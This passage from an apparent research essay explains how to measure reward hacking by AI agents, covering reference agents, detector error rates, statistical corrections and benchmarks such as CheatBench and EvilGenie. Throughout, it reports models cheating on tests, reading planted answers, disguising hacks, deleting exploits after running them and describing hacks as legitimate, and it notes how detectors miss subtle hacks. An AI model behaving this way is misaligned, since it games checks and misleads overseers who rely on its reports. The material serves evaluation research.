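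Training can be short. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 24 training steps on 103 problems adapted from ImpossibleBench, with hints about the available hacks in the prompt. Almost any pass on these problems is a hack, so the labels are reliable. The paper also trained a control in a copy of the environment with the loopholes closed, giving the evaluator both an honest and a cheating reference, much like the Qwen3-4B pair.

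Anthropic trained a far more capable cheating model for *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to see how malformed tasks affect a model. The model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of examples but was no worse than the regular model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It would comply with a harmful request if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

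Because of that dependence on a grader, such a model can be a misleading reference. If it detects no sign of grading, it may do the task without cheating, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that no shortcut exists.

### When training doesn't produce a cheat

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly failed attempt to train models to hack. The group collected about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a solution is correct. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

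Many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that slipped through weak tests. In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the difference between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew slowly, and these programs caused much of it. An evaluator who labelled all these runs as hacking would wrongly blame the detector for missing hacks that never happened.

The researchers next trained models on 371 examples of hacking, covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on the other 13. Both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B became capable of these hacks, finding about 35% of them when the prompt asked for exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

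A reference agent that hacks in 35% of its runs is still usable if the evaluator first confirms which runs contain a hack and calculates the detection rate from those runs alone. If the rate were calculated from all runs, a perfect detector would appear to catch 35% of hacks instead of 100%. The evidence used to confirm the hacks also has to differ from the detector under test, because using the same rule for both would guarantee a detection rate of 100%.

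### Why the detection rate may be too high

An agent told to cheat has no reason to be subtle. BenchJack, for instance, aims for a full score without doing any of the work, while an agent that cheats unprompted may write most of the program honestly and hack one test at the end. A detector that catches instructed hacks may well miss spontaneous ones. We know of no study that has run one detector on both kinds of hack by the same model, so we don't know how large this error is.

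The models trained with lenient and strict evaluators provide some indirect evidence. When the prompt prohibited hacking, their reasoning often hid the hack or presented it as legitimate. When the researchers questioned one of these models, it still recognised the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Models may also remove evidence of a hack, as in a case Wang and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model deleted its exploit after running it.

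Using a weak model as the reference can also make the detector look better than it is. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, reviewer models accepted or rejected submissions, some of which contained hacks. When the reviewers could see that a submission had passed the lenient evaluator, they generally accepted hacks from closed-weight models such as Claude and Gemini more often than hacks from open-weight ones. A detection rate measured on a small open model may therefore overstate how often the detector would catch hacks by the stronger agent being tested.

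The reference agent's mix of hacks matters even if each hack is realistic. Suppose a detector catches 95% of runs that edit the tests and 30% of runs that store answers. It would catch 95% of hacking runs from a reference agent that only edits tests, but only 62.5% from an agent that uses both methods equally often. Evaluators should report the detection rate for each kind of hack, because a single average makes sense only if the reference agent and the tested agent use similar mixes.

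Collections of recorded hacks make it easier to cover many kinds of hack. Zhao and colleagues mention two from 2026. TRACE has 517 runs across 54 categories of hack, and GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. Terminal Wrench has 3,632 exploit runs on 331 hackable tasks. Running these recordings through a new judge costs almost nothing, but they come from tasks outside the evaluation, and the judge may have seen public recordings in training.

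An evaluator can also ask the cheating agent for hacks that are harder to spot. The evaluator might tell it to skip the task entirely in one set of runs, to work honestly until it gets stuck in another, and to disguise the hack as a normal change in a third. If the detector catches 98% of the blatant hacks and 40% of the disguised ones, the evaluator can rely on the 98% figure only if there is good reason to think the tested agent would hack blatantly.

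### Possible hacks and likely hacks

A cheating reference can't tell us how often an ordinary agent will hack. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured both things in one study. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model in a folder that also contained the scoring script and the test data. A scripted attacker tampered with the script and read the test data during training. Ordinary agents had instructions only to improve the score, and a do-nothing control changed no files. With no protections in place, the results were:

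| | Tampered with the scoring script | Read test data during training |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attacker | 100% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Ordinary agents | 50% | 0% |
| Do-nothing control | 0% | 0% |

The attacker's results show that both hacks were possible in every run. Used as a forecast, they would have overestimated the ordinary agents' rate of tampering by 50 percentage points and their rate of using the test data by 100. The results were more useful for choosing defences. Protecting the scoring stopped all the successful hacks by ordinary agents, so researchers who tested only those agents might have concluded that the problem was solved, even though the attacker could still use the test data.

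The 50% tampering rate may reflect the study's mix of agent designs more than the tendencies of its two language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model. Both models had the same rate, and each ran equally often in two agent designs, so the average would be exactly 50% if one design always tampered and the other never did. Both are also open models well short of the frontier, so the rate is weak evidence about current leading agents.

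Atinafu and Cohen ran the control 960 times across all their conditions without a false alarm, but this also doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate for honest work. Their detector looks for edited files, so it could hardly flag a run with no edits. An honest agent that repaired a bug in the scoring script might set it off. The control was more informative about noise. In 11 of the 240 control runs without protections, the reported score differed from the trusted one although nobody had changed anything. Atinafu and Cohen treated these mismatches as inconclusive. If they had counted each as a hack, the false-alarm rate in those runs would have been 4.6%.

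SWE-bench shows a similar difference between possible and actual hacking. BenchJack could pass nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified without solving any. Wang and colleagues also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that copied known fixes from the projects' histories for about a quarter of its correct answers. The model cheated far less than the benchmark allowed, and it used a different method from BenchJack's main exploit.

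When an agent hacks much less than the cheating reference shows to be possible, it may be declining the shortcut or failing to find it. An evaluator can test this by telling the agent where to find a shortcut that the reference exploited and the detector caught, without asking the agent to use it. If the agent still does the task honestly, the low rate is good evidence of restraint, at least for that shortcut. If its hacking rate jumps, the agent had mostly been failing to find the shortcut.

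## Correcting a measured rate and placing it between the references

An honest reference provides the detector's false-alarm rate, and a cheating reference provides its detection rate. An evaluator can use these two rates to convert the share of runs the detector flags into an estimate of the share that contain a hack.

### From flagged runs to hacking runs

Let h be the share of an agent's runs that contain a hack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The detector flags a fraction d of the hacking runs and a fraction f of the honest ones, so

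flagged rate = d × h + f × (1 − h).

Solving for h gives

h = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

This correction comes from medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave the adjustment, and several recent papers apply it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, gives it in the form above as a way to estimate how often a system fails. The detector has to flag hacking runs more often than honest ones. If d equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the flagged rate is the same however often the agent hacks.

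Here is an invented example. A detector flags 3 of 100 honest reference runs, and 80 of 100 runs in which a cheating reference hacked, so f is 3% and d is 80%. The evaluator then runs two models 200 times each. The detector flags 12% of Model A's runs and 4% of Model B's. The corrected rates are:

- Model A: (12% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 11.7%
- Model B: (4% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 1.3%

The correction barely changes Model A's rate, because the detector missed about as many hacks as it wrongly flagged honest runs. Most of Model B's flags are probably false alarms, so the correction raises the ratio of Model A's rate to Model B's from three to nine.

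*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. False positives and missed hacks cancel at h = f / (f + 1 − d), which is 13% in this example. If a model hacked in half of its runs, the detector would flag only 41.5% of all runs.

An evaluator shouldn't put much weight on the ninefold ratio. It would be 3.7 if the false-alarm rate were 1% and 81 if it were 3.9%. The difference between the two corrected rates is much more stable, changing only from 10.1 to 10.5 points, because the same false-alarm rate is subtracted from both models' measured rates. This stability only helps if the detector makes the same errors on both models.

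### How precise the corrected rate is

The 3% false-alarm rate is based on three flagged runs, and its 95% interval, by the Wilson method for small counts, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. Model B's corrected rate would be 3.8% if the false-alarm rate were 1.0%, and zero if it were 4% or more, so Model B's hacking rate can't be distinguished from zero. Over the same interval, Model A's corrected rate would lie between 5.0% and 13.9%.

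This calculation varies only the false-alarm rate. The detection rate and the flagged rate also come from limited samples, and Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines all three:

variance of h = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m_honest + h² d(1 − d)/m_cheating] / (d − f)²,

where r is the flagged rate, n is the number of the agent's runs, and m_honest and m_cheating are the numbers of reference runs. For small samples they also adjust the counts, adding about two flagged and two unflagged runs to the agent's and one of each to each reference's. With these adjustments, the 95% interval is 4% to 19% for Model A and 0% to 7% for Model B.

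The formula also helps in deciding which runs to add. About 60% of the variance in Model B's estimate comes from the honest reference, and almost none from the cheating one. Ten times as many runs of Model B would narrow its interval by about a fifth (before truncation at zero), while ten times as many honest reference runs would narrow it by about a third. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of around ten reference runs of each kind, then using the results to decide how many more of each to do. Their rule gives roughly three honest runs for each cheating run when the detector flags 12% of the agent's runs, and nine when it flags 4%.

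These intervals account only for random variation. If the tested agent's hacks are subtler than the reference's and the detector actually catches 40% of them, Model A's rate is 24%, well outside its interval. More runs of the same cheating reference would not reveal this error.

Epidemiologists had to correct a low measured rate for false positives in 2020, when a survey of Santa Clara County in California found coronavirus antibodies in 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%. The test's false-positive rate was estimated at about 0.5%, but a false-positive rate of 1.5% would have accounted for every positive result. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the survey's revised interval for the share of people infected was 0.7% to 1.8%. Another analysis gave a wider interval of 0.3% to 2.1%, and the interval from a third included zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence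 Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), which used a count weighted to match the county's population, put the range at 0.09% to 3.51%. An agent evaluation that flags 1.5% of runs has the same uncertainty about false positives, usually with far fewer runs than the survey had people.

When the rate is this low, it may be better to skip the correction. People have to read the 100 honest reference runs to make sure they are honest, and they could read 100 of Model B's runs instead. If they recognise hacks reliably, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the corrected estimate. For Model A, the two methods have similar standard errors. Lee and colleagues make a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven LLM judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on using the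 same number of human labels directly.

### Several runs of the same task

The variance formula treats every run as independent, but an agent that hacks a task once will often hack it again. If there are k runs per task and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the variance of the flagged rate grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With five runs on each of 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the 200 runs give about as much precision as 67 independent runs. A flagged rate of 12% then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points instead of 4.5.

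Evaluators rarely know the correlation, but they can get around this by resampling whole tasks, a method called a cluster bootstrap. For the corrected rate it works like this:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the 40 in the evaluation, allowing repeats. Keep all the runs of each drawn task and calculate the flagged rate.
2. Recalculate the false-alarm rate from the honest reference's runs. If the reference worked on the same tasks as the agent, use the same draw for both.
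3. Recalculate the detection rate from the cheating reference's runs. If it used a limited number of exploits, draw exploits rather than runs, because the detector tends to catch or miss all runs of an exploit together.
4. Apply the correction, repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure in another field. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers computed intervals by resampling the 82 papers, redrawing the two error rates each time, and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction.

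This recipe fails when a reference count is zero or equal to its total. If a judge caught all 4 hacks, every resample will also contain only detected hacks, and the interval will be calculated as if the detection rate were exactly 100%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment avoids this because it turns 4 out of 4 into 5 out of 6.

### Zero flags and negative estimates

If a detector flags none of an agent's runs, the interval has to come from a different calculation. If the detector's long-run flag rate for the agent is x, the chance that it flags none of n independent runs is (1 − x)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for x gives the largest rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For large n, this is about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 runs.

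That bound is on the rate of flagged runs, so the evaluator divides it by the detection rate to get a bound on the rate of hacking. The result is 1.9% if the detector catches 80% of hacks and 3.7% if it catches 40%. If the 200 runs are five attempts at each of 40 tasks and the agent behaves the same way on every attempt at a given task, the effective sample size is 40, and the bound is 7% even with a perfect detector.

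The same calculation applies to the references. If an honest reference agent gets no flags in 100 runs, the false-alarm rate could still be 3%. In an evaluation that flags 4% of runs, false alarms at that rate would account for most of the flags.

A corrected rate can also be negative. If the detector flags 2% of a model's runs and the false-alarm rate is 3%, the formula gives −1.3%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-health surveys, warns that a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Chance alone can produce a small negative value. In 200 honest runs with a false-alarm rate of 3%, the expected number of flags is six, but the chance of four or fewer is more than one in four.

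For a single model, it makes sense to report a slightly negative result like this as zero and to give its upper limit, which is about 4% here with 100 reference runs of each kind. An evaluator who averages over many models or task groups should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero raises the average. If the value is large and negative, as when the detector flags 20 of 100 honest reference runs but only 2 of the agent's 200, the reference is probably a bad match, either because it does hack or because its runs contain something else that triggers the detector.

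### How accurate published detectors are

*EvilGenie* is one of the few studies to check several detectors against human review. It compared seven LLM judges on 308 submissions, 154 each from Codex and Claude Code. Each judge received the problem and the final program, but not the run or the test cases. The published percentages imply that 11 submissions were hacks, four on unambiguous problems and seven on ambiguous ones, although one caption gives a total of 12. The table shows five of the judges and the two automatic checks.

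| Detector | Hacks caught on unambiguous problems (of 4) | Hacks caught on ambiguous problems (of 7) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Passes visible tests, fails a held-out one | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Edits or deletes a test file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The held-out rule missed five hacks, nearly half of the total. Three of them had also failed some visible tests, often because the agent had hardcoded only a few answers, and the other two passed every test. Three of the rule's six false alarms were heuristics, which *EvilGenie* classes as misaligned but not as hacks. The check for edited files caught nothing because neither agent edited the test files, but it might still work very well on an agent that does.

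The best judges look almost perfect on unambiguous problems, but their detection rate there is based on only four hacks. GPT-5 caught all four, which would still happen 5% of the time if its true miss rate were 53%. Catching twenty out of twenty would lower that upper bound to 14%, and sixty out of sixty would lower it to 5%. GPT-5's false-alarm rate is based on a larger sample, with three false alarms among 297 submissions that weren't hacks (1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9%). The false-alarm rate also depends strongly on the type of problem. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1 of 286 submissions on unambiguous problems and 2 of 11 on ambiguous ones, so an evaluator with a different share of ambiguous problems would need to calculate the rate separately for each type.

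The detection rates may also be too high because of how the researchers found the hacks. They reviewed every submission that any judge or check had flagged, spot-checked the rest, and assumed that the ones they didn't review were honest. A hack that no detector flagged would therefore not be counted as a miss for any of them. Medical researchers have the same problem, since doctors usually do a confirming test only on patients with a positive result. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* discusses what can be estimated in that situation.

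For example, suppose a study of about the same size has 280 unflagged submissions, and people read a random 60 of them and find no hacks. At 95% confidence, there could still be up to 12 hacks among the 280. With 12 missed hacks, GPT-5's detection rate would be 9 out of 23, or 39%, instead of 9 out of 11, or 82%. That many missed hacks seems unlikely in contest programs because they are short, but it is more plausible in runs with hundreds of commands.

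*EvilGenie* also cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, where the detector missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. If those error rates applied to all 789 runs, the detector would have flagged about 6.4% of them, and about 70% of the flags would have been false alarms. Without the correction or a human check, the published rate would have been nearly three times the 2.3% that METR found.

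TRACE appears to offer a larger sample of hacks, but GPT-5.2's 63% can't go into the formula because it is a macro F1 score. Zhao and colleagues cite it as the share of hacks GPT-5.2 detected. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the paper behind TRACE, also describes it that way in places, but defines its "Detection Rate" as macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of hacks that the judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The macro version averages the F1 score for hacked runs and the equivalent score for benign runs.

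Judges with very different error rates can have the same macro F1 score. On a set of 268 hacked and 249 benign runs, as in TRACE, a judge that catches 35% of hacks and raises no false alarms scores 63%, and so does one that catches 63% of hacks and flags 37% of benign runs. If each flagged 12% of an agent's runs, the correction would give a hacking rate of 34% for the first judge and an impossible negative rate for the second. Using TRACE for a correction therefore requires running the judge on it and counting misses and false alarms separately.

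The 63% is also for a judge that read several runs side by side. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read one run at a time, as judges do in most evaluations. When judges read runs in groups, they were better at identifying the type of hack if more of the other runs were benign. This is a problem for the correction, which assumes that d and f don't depend on how common hacking is. An evaluator whose judge compares runs in groups should put the reference runs in groups where hacking is about as common as in the tested agent's, even though that share is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

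TRACE is also limited as a reference because a judge's error rates on it may not apply to the many agent evaluations that have no user. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the TRACE runs as imitations of coding sessions, and three engineers checked them for realism. Judges often missed a hack when the user in the session accepted the result.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction assumes that the detector treats a hack or an honest run from the tested agent as it would treat one from the reference set. Lee and colleagues require only this to stay the same, so the share of hacks can differ between the two sets. They defend the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both.

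That isn't enough when the runs themselves differ. On ImpossibleBench, LLM judges caught a far smaller share of the hacks in software repairs than in contest problems. Suppose a judge has a false-alarm rate of 3% and was measured to catch 87% of the hacks in contest problems. If it flags 12% of an agent's software repairs, correcting with the 87% detection rate gives a hacking rate of 10.7%. But if the judge catches only 50% of the hacks in those repairs, the correct rate is 19%.

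Correcting a measured rate with the wrong error rates can make it less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

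The cause was the denominator, the equivalent of d − f, which in these tests was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by 1/(d − f). That factor is 1.3 for the invented detector, whose d − f is 0.77, so a moderate mismatch would have a limited effect. For a detector that catches 30% of hacks and flags 10% of honest runs, the factor is 5.

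Fiedler recommends publishing d, f and their difference with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusions when the difference is small. He also found that a method called PPI++ was more reliable. It takes its human labels from the tested model's own output, so nothing has to carry over. For hacking rates, the estimate would be

h = share of hacks in a sample that people read + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the sample).

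Suppose a detector flags 12% of an agent's 1,000 runs. People read 100 of those runs, chosen at random, and find hacks in 10. The detector had flagged 14 of the same 100, so the sample evidently contained more suspicious runs than average. With λ = 1, the estimate drops by the full difference between 14% and 12%, from 10% to 8%. In practice, λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the detector is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared this approach with the Rogan–Gladen correction, and Fiedler reports that this approach's advantage in precision was largest when judges were weak. In the biology test, however, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

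A quicker check is to read only the runs that the detector flagged. We can use the two reference rates to predict what share of them are real hacks, which is d × h divided by the flagged rate. For Model A this is 78%, or about 19 of its 24 flagged runs. For Model B it is 26%, or about 2 of 8. If people read Model A's 24 flagged runs and find only 9 hacks, the detector raised 15 false alarms on about 190 honest runs. Its false-alarm rate for this model is then about 8%, so the 3% from the honest reference was too low.

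Once people have confirmed the flags, the evaluator no longer needs the false-alarm rate. Nine confirmed hacks in 200 runs is 4.5%, and dividing by the 80% detection rate gives 5.6%. This method probably suits evaluations like *OWE-Bench*, where a person already checks every counted finding. The evaluator still has to get the detection rate from a cheating reference, or from people reading a random sample of the unflagged runs.

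### Placing a held-out gap between two references

For a held-out gap, the honest and cheating references can serve as the two ends of a scale:

position = (agent's gap − honest gap) / (cheating gap − honest gap).

An agent at 0 has the same gap as the honest reference, and an agent at 1 has the same gap as code that only fits the visible tests. METR made a similar adjustment to acceptance rates, dividing the agents' scores by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers had accepted.

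Zhao and colleagues don't calculate a position for SpecBench, but their results for the C compiler task allow it. The compiler from Carlini's project had a gap of 14.5 points, the lookup table 97, and the median agent 55. The median agent's position is therefore

(55 − 14.5) / (97 − 14.5) = 0.49.

Setting the honest gap to zero, its value for SpecBench's own reference implementation, gives a position of 55/97, or 0.57. The cheating reference is also uncertain. If a lookup table that rejected every unfamiliar program had a gap of 77 points, the position would be 0.65 with the compiler as the honest reference and 0.71 with an honest gap of zero. Each end of the scale comes from a single program, so there is no sampling interval to calculate. Reporting the range from 0.49 to 0.71 is more informative than choosing one value.

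The scale uses the same algebra as the correction for flagged runs. If every program were either an honest one with a gap of 14.5 points or a lookup table with a gap of 97, the average gap would be a weighted average of those two values, and the position would equal the share of lookup tables. That two-way split fits flagged runs reasonably well, because a run either contains a hack or doesn't, but it doesn't fit gaps. Deliberate exploits were rare on SpecBench, so a position of 0.49 doesn't mean that half of the agents' programs were hacks. The gap of 55 is also a median rather than an average, so the position wouldn't reliably give the share of lookup tables even if the programs were of two kinds.

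Positions can fall below 0 or above 1. Gaps on the compiler task ran from 0 to 99 points, which corresponds to positions from −0.18 to 1.02. The programs with a gap of zero didn't work at all, so their negative position reflects failure rather than unusual honesty. An evaluator can leave out programs that fail most of the visible tests, or report the visible score next to the position.

On some tasks, the references will be too close together for the scale to be useful. If the honest gap is 5 points and the cheating gap is 10, an agent with a gap of 8 has a position of 0.6, but an error of 3 points in its gap could move it to 0 or 1.2. Averaging such positions with those from other tasks would give the noisiest tasks the most influence. A safer method is to average each of the three gaps over all tasks, then calculate one position from the averages. This gives little weight to tasks where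 honest and cheating programs score alike.

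## Comparing rates across models, scaffolds and prompts

A hacking rate is exposure (the share of runs in which the agent finds a shortcut) multiplied by the rate of hacking in those runs. Two agents can therefore have the same hacking rate, even when it is measured without error, but differ in how willing they are to hack. Suppose Agent A finds a shortcut in 90% of its runs and uses it in 30% of those, while Agent B finds one in 30% of its runs and uses it in 90% of those. Both agents hack in 27% of their runs.

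The difference between two agents' rates splits in a similar way. With r for the overall rate, e for exposure and c for the rate among exposed runs,

r_A − r_B = (e_A − e_B) × (c_A + c_B)/2 + (c_A − c_B) × (e_A + e_B)/2.

The part that contains e_A − e_B comes from finding shortcuts, and the rest comes from using them. In the example, the two parts are +36 and −36 points, so they cancel.

### Measuring exposure

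An evaluator needs a rule for what counts as finding a shortcut. In CheatBench's task of counting jigsaw pieces, Phan and colleagues count an agent as exposed once it has seen a pointer to the answer file, a path that leads to it, or the answer itself. Seeing only a directory name doesn't count, and the agent doesn't have to open the file. A rule like this works only for shortcuts the evaluator knows about. CheatBench has no exposure figure for software engineering, where the agent can find existing fixes in the repository's history or on the web.

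Exposure also depends partly on the tendency to hack, because an agent that looks for answer keys will find more of them. High exposure could come from thorough honest work or from a deliberate search. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by putting the clue in a file that every agent has to read, so that exposure is close to 100% for all of them.

Ignoring exposure can make other comparisons misleading. Phan and colleagues found cheating in 74.6% of episodes where the agent said it suspected its honesty was being tested, and in 62.3% of the rest. They conclude only that suspicion wasn't associated with less cheating. But an agent can't suspect that a clue is bait until it has found the clue, so exposure was probably more common in the episodes where the agent voiced suspicion. Among exposed episodes, suspicion might well be associated with less cheating.

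Older models found fewer clues and used fewer of those they found, but the size of the gap in cheating rates also varies by developer. Across four tasks (locating photographs, creative writing, protein design and business documents), Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated in an average of 14% of all the examples it attempted, while the published figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash imply 85%. The gap is much smaller for OpenAI's models, with GPT-5 cheating in 56% and the figures for GPT-6 Astra implying 61%. It also changes direction between tasks, as GPT-5 cheated much more than Astra in creative writing (95% against 35%) and much less in protein design (5% against 70%).

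### Nine agents on CheatBench

In most of CheatBench's ten categories, the researchers planted a clue that leads to something the agent isn't supposed to use.

| Category | Task | Main act that counts as cheating | Lowest and highest rate among nine agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | Prove an open conjecture | Opening a planted proof | 52–98% |
| Multimodal | Locate a photograph or count jigsaw pieces by eye | Reading the stored answer | 10–100% |
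| Creative writing | Write a piece for an interviewer | Reading another candidate's piece | 0–100% |
| Drawing competition | Draw a picture in code | Reading the hidden marking scheme | 0–100% |
| Menial computation | Factor a number or find a sum without code | Reading the answers or using code | 10–100% |
| Biology | Design a protein for a manager | Reading a colleague's designs | 10–100% |
| Knowledge work | Produce documents for a client | Reading a competitor's documents | 0–100% |
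| Board games | Win at chess or Go from a good position | Asking an engine for moves | 0–100% |
| Sycophancy | Estimate a probability | Shifting towards the user's view | 9–35% |
| Software engineering | Fix a reported bug | Looking for the existing fix | 0–68% |

The overall rate is the unweighted average of the rates in the ten categories. It ranges from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39% and GPT-6 Sol at 71.9%. The mathematics episodes account for more than half of Opus 5.5's overall rate, because the model opened the planted proof in 62% of those episodes.

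An agent's average rate is a poor guide to its rate on any one kind of task. GPT-6 Sol has nearly twice the overall rate of Muse Spark, but it never looked for an existing fix on the software engineering tasks, while Muse Spark did so on half of them, so a company choosing a coding agent would rank the two in the opposite order. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both average 75%, but DeepSeek cheated on 68% of the software tasks and in none of the board games, while Gemini cheated on 5% of the software tasks and in 93% of the board games. Each agent had only about twenty software tasks, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

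In five of the categories, the agent can't get the requested result honestly. The drawing leaderboard keeps every valid entry in sixth place. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences, and the writing checker reports a tie only for text that nearly matches the other candidate's. The photograph checker uses random coordinates instead of the photograph's actual location, and the jigsaw task in the same category is also impossible to pass honestly. The document reviewer compares the agent's pages with the competitor's for visual similarity.

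This helps when comparing models, because a stronger model can't avoid the temptation to cheat by succeeding honestly. But it also means that much of the overall rate comes from agents whose work was repeatedly rejected without explanation. Across the nine agents, cheating averaged 65% in these five categories, compared with 22% in software engineering, where an honest fix can pass. The tasks differ in other ways too, so rejection may not explain the whole difference.

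### The same model in another scaffold

The nine agents ran in their developers' own scaffolds, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT, so each rate reflects both the model and its scaffold. Phan and colleagues also ran six models in Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold. These averages leave out sycophancy, which doesn't use a scaffold.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
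| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Muse Spark had the lowest rate of the six in its own scaffold and the highest in Terminus-2. Its rate rose from 0% to 100% in both creative writing and the drawing competition. Astra's average hardly moved because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. It opened the planted proof in 90% of episodes in Codex and 50% in Terminus-2, while its rate of cheating in board games rose from 25% to 57.5%.

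The paper doesn't establish why Muse Spark changed so much between scaffolds. Muse Spark's own scaffold may contain instructions against cheating or limit which files the model comes across. Data on how often the model found the clues in each scaffold would help to separate these explanations. If it found them equally often in both, the difference would be in how it used them.

Scaffold comparisons often change something else too. *EvilGenie* found similar hacking rates for GPT-5 in Codex and in a basic agent from Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. But GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort in Codex and at high effort in Inspect, so the difference in effort could have hidden an effect of the scaffold. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports a comparison that is even harder to interpret, in which o3's hacking rates on two task suites, RE-Bench and HCAST, differed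 more than 43-fold. The suites used different scaffolds, and METR also searched them differently. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the task families where these had revealed hacking. On HCAST, it used a model to flag runs and reviewed those. When METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods together found five hacks, of which the search for high scores missed two and the model missed one.

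The test environment can matter as much as the scaffold. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, hardening the environment with four measures cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Alone, running the grader outside the agent's workspace and protecting its files reduced the rate to 3.8%, removing files the task didn't require reduced it to 4.1%, checking each step to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate outputs to 5.2%. The models were the same throughout, so comparing a model in the ordinary environment with an identical one in the hardened environment would show an eightfold difference. Hardening makes scores more trustworthy mostly by removing opportunities to hack, and it doesn't make the agent more honest.

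### Sibling models as baselines

When two models share a starting point and only one received a certain kind of training, the other can serve as a baseline for measuring that training's effect. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes this comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 hacked in 0.6% of evaluations (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%).

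The paper acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A difference in capability is a less likely explanation, because R1-Zero and V3 solved similar shares of the tasks (81.2% and 77.8%), and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most (88.5%) without hacking at all.

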